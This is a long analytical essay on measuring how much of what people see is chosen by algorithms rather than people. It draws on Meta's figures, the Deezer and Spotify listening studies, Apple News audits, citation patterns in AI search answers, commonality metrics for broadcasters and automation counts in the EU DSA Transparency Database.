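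The court did not accept the FTC's market definition, but the supermarket comparison still shows how shares of time can mislead about why people use an app. A grandmother might open Facebook to see a photograph of her grandson and then watch videos for twenty minutes. Videos would account for nearly all her time on the app, although she opened it for the photograph. Zuckerberg testified that connecting with friends and family remains one of the core purposes of Facebook and Instagram.

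The court was sure that people would not want the apps of ten years ago back, but it left open whether today's apps are worse than they would have been if Meta had faced more competition. It noted that this would be hard to prove. Users' preference for Reels over an older Instagram therefore doesn't show that they prefer Meta's way of choosing Reels to one that another company, or the users themselves, might have designed.

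### The 70% and 80% claims about YouTube and Netflix

Two older percentages are still widely quoted. The first dates from January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said at the CES technology fair that recommendations drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching YouTube. The usual source is a report of the remark by the news site CNET. Mohan was describing watch time, not the number of videos, and did not publish a definition of a recommendation. The term presumably covered the homepage and the videos YouTube lines up to play next, both of which can include channels the viewer already subscribes to.

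YouTube's 2018 figure of 70% predates Shorts, which people mostly watch by swiping from one suggested video to the next. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company's engineering vice-president Cristos Goodrow wrote that recommendations drove more viewing than either subscriptions or search, but he gave no percentage. The FTC v. Meta opinion describes YouTube but doesn't give a percentage either. There appears to be no current figure. The 2018 figure is unrelated to the 70% reported for TikTok's For You feed.

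In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Netflix executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that the recommender system influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed. They attributed the other 20% to search. A 2012 post on Netflix's engineering blog had put the share at 75% of what people watched.

"Influenced" is a broad standard. With only two categories, everything a viewer did not search for counts as recommended, apparently including the next episode of a series she had been watching all week. Aridor and colleagues counted continued viewing separately in their own data but still used the old 80% figure in 2026, which suggests that Netflix had not published a replacement, although the company could calculate one from its logs.

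### Reasons for publishing a share, and ways of checking it

Companies tend to publish these percentages when a high figure helps them. In April 2024 Meta raised its forecast for that year's capital spending to between $35 billion and $40 billion, and Zuckerberg warned investors that its new AI products would take years to pay off. He cited the percentages for Facebook and Instagram as signs that AI was already producing results. A year later, in court, Meta benefited from showing how little time people spent viewing friends' posts, because this made its apps look more like TikTok.

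Both audiences therefore gave Meta a reason to emphasise the algorithm, but it might prefer to talk about users' choices in the youth-related trials it listed among its legal risks in July 2026. These incentives affect which figures people get to see, though they do not mean that the figures are false. They may also explain why the recommended share disappeared from the prepared remarks. Once more than half of the content people saw on Instagram was recommended, a further rise would have impressed investors less than extra viewing time, which brings in advertising revenue more directly.

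Investors can't see the logs behind a number given on a call, and journalists can confirm only that an executive said it. The trial in the FTC's five-year lawsuit against Meta was a much stricter test, because the FTC could demand internal documents, question executives under oath and hire experts to examine the data. Even so, most of the shares in the opinion come from Meta's own exhibits, and the judge had to guess why two sources gave 15% and 25% for what looked like the same thing.

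Outside researchers could check some of this, including the 17% figure, by counting friends' posts and timing videos for a sample of users who donate their data or record their screens. They would have more trouble telling why a post from a followed account appeared on a given day, because the company keeps its ranking scores private.

Meta evidently has the data to publish a better disclosure. The court's opinion cites internal breakdowns of time on Facebook and Instagram from early 2023 and January 2025, detailed enough for the court to compare the two years. If Meta published such a breakdown annually, with posts and minutes separated into those from friends, followed accounts, strangers and advertisers, readers could calculate whichever share they needed.

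## Deezer: dividing music listening among users, editors and algorithms

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has given researchers a more detailed breakdown than Meta has given the public. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) analysed everything that 8,639 paying subscribers in France played during 2019, about 51 million plays. Deezer's logs record how the listener reached the song in each play. Listeners picked the song themselves in 79% of plays ("organic" access), while 7% came from Deezer's editors and 14% from its algorithms. This is the clearest direct count of its kind, but the data are now seven years old.

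### The rules for labelling a play

A play is organic if the listener found the song through the search bar or started it from their own favourites or playlists. It is editorial if it came from a playlist made by Deezer's staff, such as "Rock & Chill". It is algorithmic if a recommendation engine proposed the song, for example through Flow (Deezer's personalised automatic mix) or autoplay, which adds more songs after the ones the listener chose.

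Villermet and colleagues note that the listener chooses the access mode in all three cases, so their labels show only who proposed the song. The labels also don't show how the listener first came across it.

The team left out plays shorter than 30 seconds, assuming they were skips. This removes the recommendations that listeners rejected at once. If people skip unfamiliar songs more often than their own favourites, the algorithm's share of all songs that started playing was higher than 14%. The sample also excludes non-paying users, who made up about half of Deezer's 14 million monthly users at the time and may have listened differently.

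### Four groups of listeners

The team sorted the subscribers into four groups by their mix of access modes. The percentages below describe a typical member of each group.

| Group | Listeners | Organic | Algorithmic | Editorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 5,381 (62%) | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Organic | 1,614 (19%) | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Algorithmic | 989 (11%) | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Editorial | 655 (8%) | 55% | 7% | 38% |

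The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary because listeners fall along a continuum, but the differences are large. Most subscribers used Deezer much as they would a record collection, while about one in nine typically let the algorithm choose more than half of their music.

Weighting these typical shares by group size gives a rough overall split of 80% organic, 13% algorithmic and 7% editorial. This estimate is not from the paper, and it counts every listener equally. The published split of 79%, 14% and 7% counts every play equally, so heavy listeners influence it more. The two splits agree to within a percentage point, which suggests that heavy listeners relied on the algorithm about as much as everyone else.

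As in Marta's feed, the human share depends on whose choices count. It is 86% if listeners' own choices count, and 7% if only those of Deezer's staff do.

### Testing the labels

An algorithm sometimes decides which listeners see an editor's playlist on their home page. Villermet and colleagues count the resulting plays as editorial because a person chose the songs. That is reasonable, although a playlist's position can matter more than its contents. INFORMS's *New Research* (2025), a summary of a study of Spotify in the journal *Marketing Science*, reports that a place on the app's search page increases a playlist's audience more than adding tracks by major-label superstars does. It is unclear how many of Deezer's editorial plays began with an algorithmic placement. If all of them did and were counted as algorithmic, the algorithm's share would rise from 14% to 21%.

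People also influence the algorithmic plays. Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues (2024) write in *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* that many streaming services employ curators to guide their automatic selections, so most curation combines human and machine choices. *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting* similarly argues that the "man-versus-machine" division of playlists does not hold in practice.

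Saved songs could change the total much more, because organic plays make up so much of it. Suppose Marta first hears the street musician's single in Flow, saves it and plays it forty more times. The log would contain one algorithmic play and forty organic ones. She chose the song forty times, but she might never have heard of it without the algorithm. The same problem arises on social media when someone follows an account that an algorithm suggested.

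Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, tried to measure this effect. They followed 2,701 people who had joined Deezer in September 2017 and used it regularly for about two years. They say a listener adopts a song if Deezer recommends it before she has ever played it organically and she later does so.

They gave each group an adoption score, which is the share of recommended songs that listeners went on to adopt, with a discount for songs that took several recommendations. A song adopted after one recommendation counts as 1, and a song adopted after four counts as a half. They applied the discount because a listener who needed several recommendations may have adopted the song because of something else, such as hearing it on the radio, although the repetition itself could also have persuaded her. For algorithmic recommendations,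 the score was 0.25 among very organic listeners and 0.09 among the most algorithmic ones. People who rarely used recommendations were more likely to keep the songs they found that way, while the heaviest users seem to have treated the automatic mixes more like a radio.

Shakespeare and Roth then credited each play of an adopted song to the access mode that had introduced it. By this count, all the groups were "markedly less organic", especially those who already relied on recommendations. The paper charts the change but gives no percentages. For example, if the algorithm had introduced the songs behind a fifth of all organic plays in the 2019 data, its share of plays would rise from 14% to 30%.

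This relabelling can give the algorithm too much credit, because the first play on Deezer may not be the first time the listener heard the song. Someone who has loved a song since 1995 would count as having adopted it if Flow played it before she searched for it. Algorithms also recommend songs that listeners have already picked, and those plays are logged as algorithmic. Shakespeare and Roth left this reverse case for later research.

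Classifying autoplay as algorithmic is debatable for a different reason. The listener didn't pick the next song, so the label is right about what chose it. But she started the music and could have stopped it at any time. Someone cooking dinner may be happy to give up the choice of songs. Villermet and colleagues give no separate figure for autoplay. If it made up half of the algorithmic plays and they had counted those as organic, the algorithmic share would have been 7%.

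| Who gets the credit | Organic | Editorial | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used in the study | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Algorithm gets all editorial plays, for displaying the playlists | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Algorithm gets a fifth of organic plays, for introducing the songs | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| Listener gets half of algorithmic plays, for letting autoplay run | 86% | 7% | 7% |

Only the first row is a measurement. The second is an upper limit, and the fractions in the last two are invented. Combining the changes in the second and third rows would raise the algorithmic share to 37%, so under these assumptions the same 51 million plays could support any figure from 7% to 37%.

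### Effects on variety

Villermet and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether recommendations narrow what people listen to. They measured variety by how often people repeated songs and how popular the artists were. To measure popularity, they divided artists into four tiers so that each tier accounted for the same number of plays. The top tier contained 73 artists and the bottom tier nearly 167,000.

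Editorial playlists leaned toward more popular artists, and algorithms toward less popular ones. Algorithms accounted for 9% of the plays of the 73 biggest artists and 18% of the plays in the third tier. Editorial playlists accounted for 8% of plays in each of the top two tiers and 5% in each of the bottom two. Listeners differed in the same way, with the algorithmic group giving 17% of its plays to the 73 biggest artists and the editorial group giving them 29%.

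Listeners tended to repeat songs in the access mode they used most and to explore more widely in the others. Editorial playlists therefore gave more variety to people who usually listened to Flow, while people who relied on those playlists often heard the same songs on them again. Very organic listeners repeated songs the most overall.

None of this shows that recommendations cause people to explore, because curious listeners may use recommendations more. Evidence from other services also conflicts. A 2020 study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which Shakespeare and Roth cite, found that algorithmic listening was less diverse than organic listening.

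The team also compared the subscribers with French radio stations. Most stations repeated songs more than most groups of listeners did, but two public broadcasters, FIP and France Musique, repeated them less than any group. If people chose the music on all these stations, a measure of human control would give them the same score, even though some play a far narrower range of songs than others.

### Newer figures from Deezer, Spotify and the UK

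Deezer's split seems to have changed little by 2023. In *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE*, Marey, Sguerra and Moussallam (2024) found that about 80% of the Deezer streams they studied, from January 2022 to May 2023, were organic. The comparison with 79% in 2019 is rough because the researchers studied only users who had answered a survey about their habits, and excluded the less active ones. They also divided streams only into organic and algorithmic, without explaining which category included editorial playlists.

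Spotify told investors in its 2018 share prospectus that it programmed about 31% of all listening, up from less than 20% two years earlier. This figure includes both playlists made by its editors, such as RapCaviar, and automatic ones, such as Discover Weekly, so the closest equivalent on Deezer is the 21% that editors and algorithms account for together. Like Meta, Spotify had a reason to emphasise a high figure, because it was presenting itself to investors as able to help artists find an audience.

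The influence on particular songs can also be much larger than the average. The prospectus describes how "The Other", a song by the then little-known singer Lauv, grew to about 750,000 streams a day after Spotify added it to the playlist Today's Top Hits. About 70% of those streams came from playlists that Spotify programmed. The power to make one obscure song popular may matter more for cultural selection than the share of all listening.

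The most detailed comparison of services is in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming final report* (2022), which used data from the companies themselves. Across all music streaming services in 2021, about 20% of UK streams came from the services' own playlists and another 11% from autoplay or automatic stations. User-curated playlists supplied 42%. The regulator published only ranges for individual services:

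| Source of UK streams, 2021 | Spotify | YouTube Music | Apple | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' playlists | 5–10% | 5–10% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Algorithmic playlists | 10–20% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Stations or radio | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 20–30% |
| Autoplay | 5–10% | 0–5% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| User-curated playlists | 50–60% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| Not from a playlist | 10–20% | 40–50% | 40–50% | 40–50% |

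Deezer's split doesn't represent the whole industry. Algorithmic playlists alone supplied at least 30% of streams on YouTube Music, and stations supplied at least 20% on Amazon. Spotify's own playlists, editorial and algorithmic together, supplied between 15% and 30% of its UK streams. This range doesn't suggest that their share had kept growing since 2018, although the 31% in the prospectus covered Spotify as a whole and may have included other kinds of playlist.

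The user-curated category, which covers more than half of Spotify's UK streams, includes playlists by outside companies and other individuals, so it doesn't measure how often people chose their own songs. One such playlist was Hipster International, made by the investor Sean Parker, which Spotify credits with helping to launch the singer Lorde. The Competition and Markets Authority also warns that people often fill their playlists with songs they found through the service's recommendations, which is also a problem with saved songs.

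There is some evidence of a more recent shift towards automatic mixes. Loudest's *The Spotify Effect*, an undated trade-press article, reports a music marketing firm's analysis of 25.3 billion Spotify streams. Algorithmic playlists and mixes accounted for 18.7% of the streams since 2015 and just over 21% in the latest year. The sample covers several hundred artists and may not represent Spotify as a whole. The firm also counted On Repeat and Repeat Rewind as algorithmic, but these playlists, as their names suggest, mostly return songs the listener has already played a lot.

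In *Study reveals how Spotify algorithms affect listening and discovery*, Houghton puts the growth at 12% in twelve months. Since 21% is about 12% higher than 18.7%, this figure may compare the latest year with the average for the whole period rather than with the year before.

The marketing firm also reports that emerging artists get 59.9% of their listens from "programmed" sources, while the most popular artists get 64.2% from "active" ones. But most of the programmed listening comes from user playlists, which the Deezer researchers would generally count as organic. The 59.9% figure is therefore not evidence that algorithms choose most of what people hear from emerging artists.

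There appears to be no newer overall share from Deezer or Spotify. A new one would be harder to interpret, because Spotify now offers tools such as Smart Shuffle and song suggestions to "refresh" users' own playlists. A user's own playlist can therefore include songs that software proposed.

### Why music is easier to measure than a social feed

Songs play one at a time, and a streaming service can log every play. Deezer also logs how the listener reached the song, whether through the search bar, an editor's playlist or an automatic mix. Facebook's main feed has no such separation, so every post in it would have the same access mode, "feed".

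A complete listening log is much less useful if it doesn't record the access mode. *Project Qualia* (2026) used listening histories from Last.fm, a service that records what people play on other music apps. The data list the songs but not how each one came to play, and autoplay leaves natural-looking gaps between tracks, so the researchers couldn't separate autoplayed songs from those people had picked, or even estimate autoplay's share. They trained a model to learn which songs belong together from what people played in the same session, and they acknowledge that it may partly have learned the streaming services' recommendation logic instead.

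Researchers depend on the company to share its logs. The 2019 analysis had five authors, one of whom worked at Deezer, and the 2024 paper had three, all of whom worked there. The data for the later paper came from RECORDS, a publicly funded French research project that planned to release anonymised listening histories and survey answers during 2024. With histories like these, other researchers could label the same plays themselves and see how much the shares change.

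## Apple News and AI assistants: who selects the news

Outsiders could once compare human and automated selection on Apple News, the app preinstalled on iPhones, without seeing company logs. In 2019 the app had more than 85 million monthly users, and its main page had two prominent lists. Apple's editors chose about five Top Stories at a time from 100 to 200 pitches a day, and an algorithm chose up to six Trending Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recorded both lists for two months.

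### The 2019 audit

The researchers first checked whether everyone saw the same Trending Stories, because otherwise a record from one phone would describe only one reader's feed. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $4 each to open the app exactly on the hour and send a screenshot. Of the 83 screenshots with the right time, 74 contained only headlines that also appeared on a control device with no reading history. The other nine each had one headline that was missing from the control device's current list but present in its previous one. A slow refresh explains this better than personalisation does.

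Bandy and Diakopoulos next used two simulated iPhones to test whether location affected which stories appeared. They set one phone's location to Apple's headquarters and the other's to each of the 50 state capitals in turn, and the two lists of stories matched every time. They could therefore use a single simulated phone to represent the whole country when they collected stories from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

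| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Average time on the list | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Number of sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the largest source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three largest | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the ten largest | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness of sources | 0.780 | 0.689 |

Evenness here is the Shannon diversity index, −Σ p ln p, divided by its maximum possible value, where p is each source's share of the stories. It would be 1 if every source supplied the same number of stories. The editors and the algorithm used almost the same number of sources, but the algorithm chose its top sources far more often than the editors chose theirs. CNN alone supplied 505 of the Trending Stories.

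The topics differed too. Some two- and three-word phrases were much more common in one list's headlines than in the other's. Typical Trending phrases included "Kate Middleton", "Justin Bieber" and "Florida man", while the editors' list had "Affordable Care Act", "border wall" and "Brexit deal", along with a lighter one, "Avengers: Endgame". The editors also picked stories from regional papers such as the Miami Herald, which the algorithm never did.

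The algorithm's share of this selection depends on what is counted, as it did in Marta's feed. It chose 71% of the stories collected but filled only six of the eleven places (55%) on a large screen. It replaced its stories more quickly, so each had less time in front of readers. Nobody outside Apple could count the readers, because the company tightly restricts data on what people do in the app.

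Editors do not always spread attention more widely than algorithms. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier study by Brown, in which six publishers supplied 75% of the Top Stories that Apple's editors chose in the UK. In the US, ten sources supplied the same share of the stories the algorithm chose. The UK has fewer large news outlets, which may explain some of the difference, but the editors' habits and instructions probably matter as well.

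### How Apple News selects stories now

Apple News now mixes editors' choices with personalised ones. The 2025 version of Apple's *Get started with News on iPhone* says that editors curate Top Stories and some other areas. The introduction to the News app in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current system, describes a Today feed that contains the channels and topics a reader follows, along with stories that Siri suggests based on reading habits. It mentions neither editors nor Trending Stories. Editors still host an audio briefing of the day's top stories, according to Apple's March 2026 privacy notice for the app, and pick stories for Apple's newsletters, according to the privacy notice for those. Readers in some countries can choose a personalised newsletter. To personalise it, software on the phone groups them with thousands of people who have similar interests.

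Researchers could still use one simulated phone to record Top Stories if the list remains the same for everyone, but they would need screenshots or donated data from many readers to audit the rest of the feed.

Readers have less control over the editors' choices than over the algorithm's. In 2019, blocking an outlet removed it from Trending Stories. According to the 2025 guide, a story from a blocked outlet still appears in the areas that editors curate, with a grey headline and a message about the block. An index of human control such as Sahoo's would give the editors' area the higher score, although it is the part of the app that readers can change least.

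The selection has also become a political issue. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to Apple in February to complain that Apple News "suppressed" conservative outlets, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026). Wulfsohn, a Fox News reporter, describes a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group. Of 620 stories featured in January, the group attributed 440 to left-leaning outlets, 180 to centrist ones and none to right-leaning ones. Sellers' *Apple News is (again) accused of promoting left-leaning media outlets* (2026) reports that a later count found 11 right-leaning stories out of 504.

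The January count is hard to attribute to chance. If even 1% of the suitable stories had come from right-leaning outlets, 620 random picks would have missed all of them only about one time in 500. But the count doesn't show whether editors avoided these outlets, an algorithm ranked them low, or the outlets gave Apple little to choose from. In 2019 editors featured only articles in Apple's own publishing format, which excluded outlets that didn't use it. The result also depends on the group's ratings of which outlets lean left or right.

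### Google's feeds and search summaries

Google Discover is a feed of articles in Google's phone app. Software picks the articles for each person without an editor's list or a search, so the selection is fairly easy to attribute. It is harder to find out which outlets the feed favours, because two people who open the app at the same moment can see different articles.

Studies of Google News, a separate service, show how researchers could approach this. Bandy and Diakopoulos describe one in which Nechushtai and Lewis tested whether real users with different politics and locations received different recommendations. The users received very similar ones, and five outlets supplied 49% of the 1,653 stories. The 2019 finding shouldn't be applied to Discover, but the same design would work there, with volunteers recording their feeds at agreed times.

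Visits to publishers' sites are another possible measure. Trielli and Diakopoulos obtained visit records for 2,639 articles and estimated how much extra traffic each position in Google's Top Stories box brought. The same method could estimate how much traffic a place in Discover brings a publisher. It would work badly for the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results, because someone who reads only the summary has received a selection of news without any publisher recording a visit. Visits could therefore fall while the amount of news that software selects rises.

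### Which outlets AI assistants cite

Assistants usually answer a news question by searching the web and writing a reply with links, which are the easiest part to count. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. The answers came from AI Search Arena, a platform that compares the systems head to head on users' questions.

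The answers contained over 366,000 citations, of which 9% were to news sources, or about one news citation for every two answers. A few outlets received a large share of the news citations, and the most-cited outlets differed by company. The systems rarely cited outlets with low credibility. The cited outlets leaned clearly liberal, although this finding, like the Apple News count, needs a baseline. Earlier research on Google search suggested that outlets with left-leaning audiences might appear more often simply because they publish more, or more recently.

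Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets significantly affected which answers users preferred. A company that tunes its assistant to users' ratings would therefore learn little from those ratings about its choice of outlets, so any correction would have to come from its own staff, from publishers or from regulators.

The 9% is a share of all citations, including those in answers to questions unrelated to news. It doesn't show how many people follow the news through assistants, and visitors to a site for comparing AI systems may ask unusual questions. The systems Yang studied are at least a year and a half old. A newer audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), examines whether the pages that AI search engines cite were themselves written by AI. If they were, software would have both written and selected them.

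Yang's comparison between companies does not test stability, meaning whether one assistant gives the same sources each time. The 2019 audit offers a good model for such a test. Thirty people could ask an assistant the same question at the same minute, since an hour's delay can change the news itself. Researchers could then calculate the overlap between each pair of answers by dividing the number of shared outlets by the length of the shorter list. If one answer cites the BBC, The Guardian and the Associated Press, and another cites the BBC and CNN, the overlap is 1/2. Low overlap would mean that a single set of answers, however carefully collected, is weak evidence of what other people saw.

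### Siri AI and its paid publishers

On 30 November 2026, Apple announced that it would pay publishers to use their reporting in answers from Siri AI, its voice assistant. The first group of publishers includes the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, The Guardian, Newsmax and The Washington Post (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). According to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*, each publisher is paid based on how much Siri AI uses that publisher's content, and the assistant runs on Google's Gemini models.

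Several parties therefore share responsibility for a single answer. Apple's staff negotiate with publishers, Google's model does much of the writing, and the publishers decide whether to take part. Paying publishers by use also gives them a reason to write what the assistant tends to pick up, much as streaming gives musicians a reason to shorten song introductions.

Scire tried the assistant on the day of the announcement. When asked for news around Boston, it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of which were on Apple's list. When asked for the day's top news, it named five stories and linked to two sources. For the weekend, it named three top stories without citing anything for them, and its only two links led to a South African site's report about a United Nations conference and to a press release about supply chains.

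This was an informal test with a handful of questions, and Apple may not have finished connecting its new partners. The test still shows a problem with counting citations. A researcher who coded the weekend answer by its links would credit the selection to the South African site and the press release, which covered none of the three main stories, and not to the outlets behind those stories.

### Why an answer is hard to count

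In Apple News, selecting a story and writing it were separate jobs. An editor could put an article at the top of the list, but a reader who opened it saw what the newspaper had published. An AI assistant chooses sources, decides which facts come first and rewrites them in the same reply. Suppose a local paper reports that the council has approved a tram line and that shopkeepers plan to sue. If the assistant mentions only the approval, it has made a significant editorial choice, but counting stories or sources would not reveal it.

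Marta helps select the news through the question she asks. If she asks whether the council approved the tram line, she chooses the topic and the assistant finds a source. If she asks what happened today, she sets the date and the assistant chooses the topics. Many questions fall between these two. If she asks for "important" local news, for example, the assistant decides what is important. A figure for algorithmic selection that combines all these questions could rise just because people began to ask vaguer ones.

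Coders could split each answer into separate factual claims and record whether the question asked for each claim, which source supports it, and whether the answer links to that source. They would also need to read the sources to see what the assistant left out. This is slow, but it would distinguish looking up a council vote for a user who asks about it from selecting that vote as the day's main event.

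None of this measures what Marta would have done without Siri AI. She might have opened the newspaper's app, seen the same story on television or read no news at all. A company could estimate this with a holdback, as Spotify did for songs. Researchers outside the company could pay volunteers to avoid assistants for a few weeks, although people who know they are being studied may change their habits.

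### Public-service broadcasters and commonality

Editors at public-service broadcasters such as the BBC work under a mandate that commercial platforms don't have. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes its main principles as universality, diversity and citizenship. These broadcasters are supposed to be independent of the state, accountable to the public, and provide some shared cultural experience as well as programmes for different communities. A fully personalised homepage can undermine that shared experience, because even if each viewer is happy with it, the audience may have little in common to talk about.

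Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, proposed a way to measure this. Editors first choose categories that they want the whole audience to know, such as films by women or films from West Africa. Commonality is then the probability that every user becomes familiar with the category:

F(u,g) = Σ p(i) · R(u,i,g)

C(g) = Π F(u,g)

In the first line, R(u,i,g) is the share of all items in category g that appear in the first i places of user u's list, and p(i) is the probability that the user stops at place i. Summing over the places in the list gives F, the user's familiarity with the category. The second line multiplies all users' familiarity values together.

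Suppose a broadcaster has four Welsh-language dramas and three viewers, each of whom looks through the whole list. System A recommends two of the dramas to everyone. System B recommends all four to Ana and Ben and none to Marta.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's familiarity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben's familiarity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marta's familiarity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Commonality | 0.125 | 0 |

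System B is better on average, but it has no commonality because it leaves Marta out. Position also matters when viewers don't read the whole list. If half of them stop after each title, a drama in third place reaches only a quarter of them.

Because the measure multiplies viewers' familiarity scores, one viewer who sees nothing brings the result to zero. Even when everyone's familiarity is 0.5, an audience of ten has a commonality of only about 0.001, so the raw number can't be used to compare a small broadcaster with a large one. Taking the geometric mean (the cube root in this example) would solve that problem and return System A to 0.5, but it would not help System B.

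Ferraro and colleagues compared about twenty recommendation algorithms on a public set of film ratings from 6,040 people. Algorithms that predicted individual tastes more accurately tended to have lower commonality. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2023 paper extended the test to music and books, where the conflict largely disappeared. The correlations were −0.21 for films, 0.45 for music and 0.07 for books, so personalisation doesn't always conflict with shared experience.

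These tests used old ratings and listening histories, with categories chosen by the researchers. They assumed that everyone started with the same knowledge and became familiar with whatever was recommended to them. The measure does not show whether people watched the programmes, which a broadcaster would want to know. It also does not show whether viewers realise that others have seen the same thing, which is arguably what makes an experience shared.

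Commonality also doesn't depend on who selects the news. In 2019 Apple's editors and its algorithm, which tended to select celebrity stories, each showed the same list to the whole country, so either could have familiarised everyone with a category of news.

### When an algorithm follows an editor's rule

A broadcaster's editors could reserve the top spot on every homepage for a regional news story and let an algorithm choose the story. Whether this is human or machine curation depends on whether reserving the spot or choosing the story seems more important.

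The best case for calling the selection human is that the editors made the decision with public consequences. Without their rule, the algorithm might have shown most people no regional news. The editors can explain the rule, publish it, and change it if it works badly. They can also apply it to millions of homepages, far too many to arrange by hand. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* takes a similar view, treating editors, audiences and software as parts of one system. It cites the researcher Nick Seaver, who argues that no algorithm runs without people, and that anyone who can't find them should look for "a bigger loop".

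But every system has a human in the loop if its designers count, since people also wrote YouTube's rule to favour watch time. The case for calling it machine curation is that no editor chose the particular story, or perhaps even read it. The algorithm could satisfy the rule every day with a footballer's house move and never show the council's budget, and choosing between those stories is a news editor's job. The ICO's draft guidance supports this side because it doesn't count design as human involvement.

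The strength of each case depends on how far the rule narrows the choice. Suppose 200 stories are available and 12 are regional. Narrowing 200 stories to one takes between seven and eight halvings. The editors' rule cuts the 200 to 12, which is about four halvings, and the algorithm picks one of the 12, which is about three and a half, so they contribute almost equally. A rule that only excluded five graphic stories would barely narrow the choice, and calling the result human curation would overstate the editors' role.

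This calculation assumes that all 200 stories are equally likely to be picked, but they never are. If the algorithm would have put a regional story first anyway, the rule changed nothing that day. The broadcaster could measure the rule's effect by running the algorithm with and without it and counting how many homepages differ. It could also publish two entries for each place on the page, one naming who set the rule and the other naming what picked the story, and let readers decide which deserves the credit.

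## The EU's moderation database: counting automated decisions

When a platform in the European Union removes or demotes an item for breaking a rule, it must declare whether software made the decision. The European Commission has published these declarations in the DSA Transparency Database since 25 September 2023. Hundreds of services fill in the same form, so the database appears to provide a cross-platform count, which company figures and listening logs can't.

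### What a platform has to file

If a platform removes the street musician's clip because the tune matches a copyrighted recording, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the musician a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the law or rule behind it and the facts of the case. This duty applies to all hosting services, including cloud storage. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must send a copy to the European Commission under Article 24(5), after deleting any personal data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the database holds only the statements, so nobody can look up the clip there.

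The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two compulsory fields about automation in the form. "Automated detection" is a yes-or-no field for whether software found the item. "Automated decision" has three options: fully automated, partially automated and not automated. If software found the musician's clip and a moderator then watched it and decided to remove it, the platform could enter "yes" in the first field and "not automated" in the second. An analyst who used the first field to count automated decisions would wrongly include this removal.

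### Where the 43% comes from

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. It listed 43% of decisions as fully automated.

Most of those decisions probably had little to do with culture. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* (Maynard) reports that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them for product listings it has delisted as out of scope. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. If they kept up that rate in 2026, they supplied about a sixth of the total. At that share, a switch by all eight from entirely human to entirely automated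 decisions would have raised the headline share of automated decisions by only 17 percentage points.

The total also swings widely. The European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page, which covers six months at a time, held 10.7 billion statements in April 2025. The Commission showed 2.4 billion in late June 2026, and ten weeks later the total was up by more than half. A change in how one or two shops file statements is a more likely explanation than a change in what Europeans could watch or read.

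Figures for individual platforms are more useful. Trujillo and colleagues report these for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Fully automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | None |
| TikTok | 169.3 | 91% |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 53.2 | None |
| X | 0.2 | Almost none |

YouTube (51.9 million statements), Snapchat (2.5 million) and LinkedIn (0.2 million) appear only in a chart of automation, without exact percentages.

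If Pinterest and X count as zero, 154 million of the 576 million decisions by the five platforms in the table were fully automated, a pooled share of 27%. The unweighted average of the platforms' percentages is 18%. The pooled share is higher because TikTok filed 29% of the statements but makes up only a fifth of the unweighted average. Weighting each platform by its monthly EU users, as Sahoo's index might, also happens to give 18%.

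Now suppose an invented shopping service joins the table with 3 billion statements.

| | Pooled share | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Five social platforms | 27% | 18% |
| With a shop that automates 40% of its decisions | 38% | 22% |
| With a shop that automates 10% of its decisions | 13% | 17% |

The social platforms behave identically in all three rows. The pooled share changes mostly with the shop, while the average changes by only a few points.

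The unweighted average has the opposite weakness, because it counts X's 0.2 million statements as much as Facebook's 184 million. The problem would be far worse across the whole database. Maynard found that the 60 largest filers account for about 99.97% of all statements, so the other 300 or so would make up more than four-fifths of an unweighted average despite filing only about 0.03% of statements. Listing each platform's share separately avoids both problems, but doesn't give a single overall figure.

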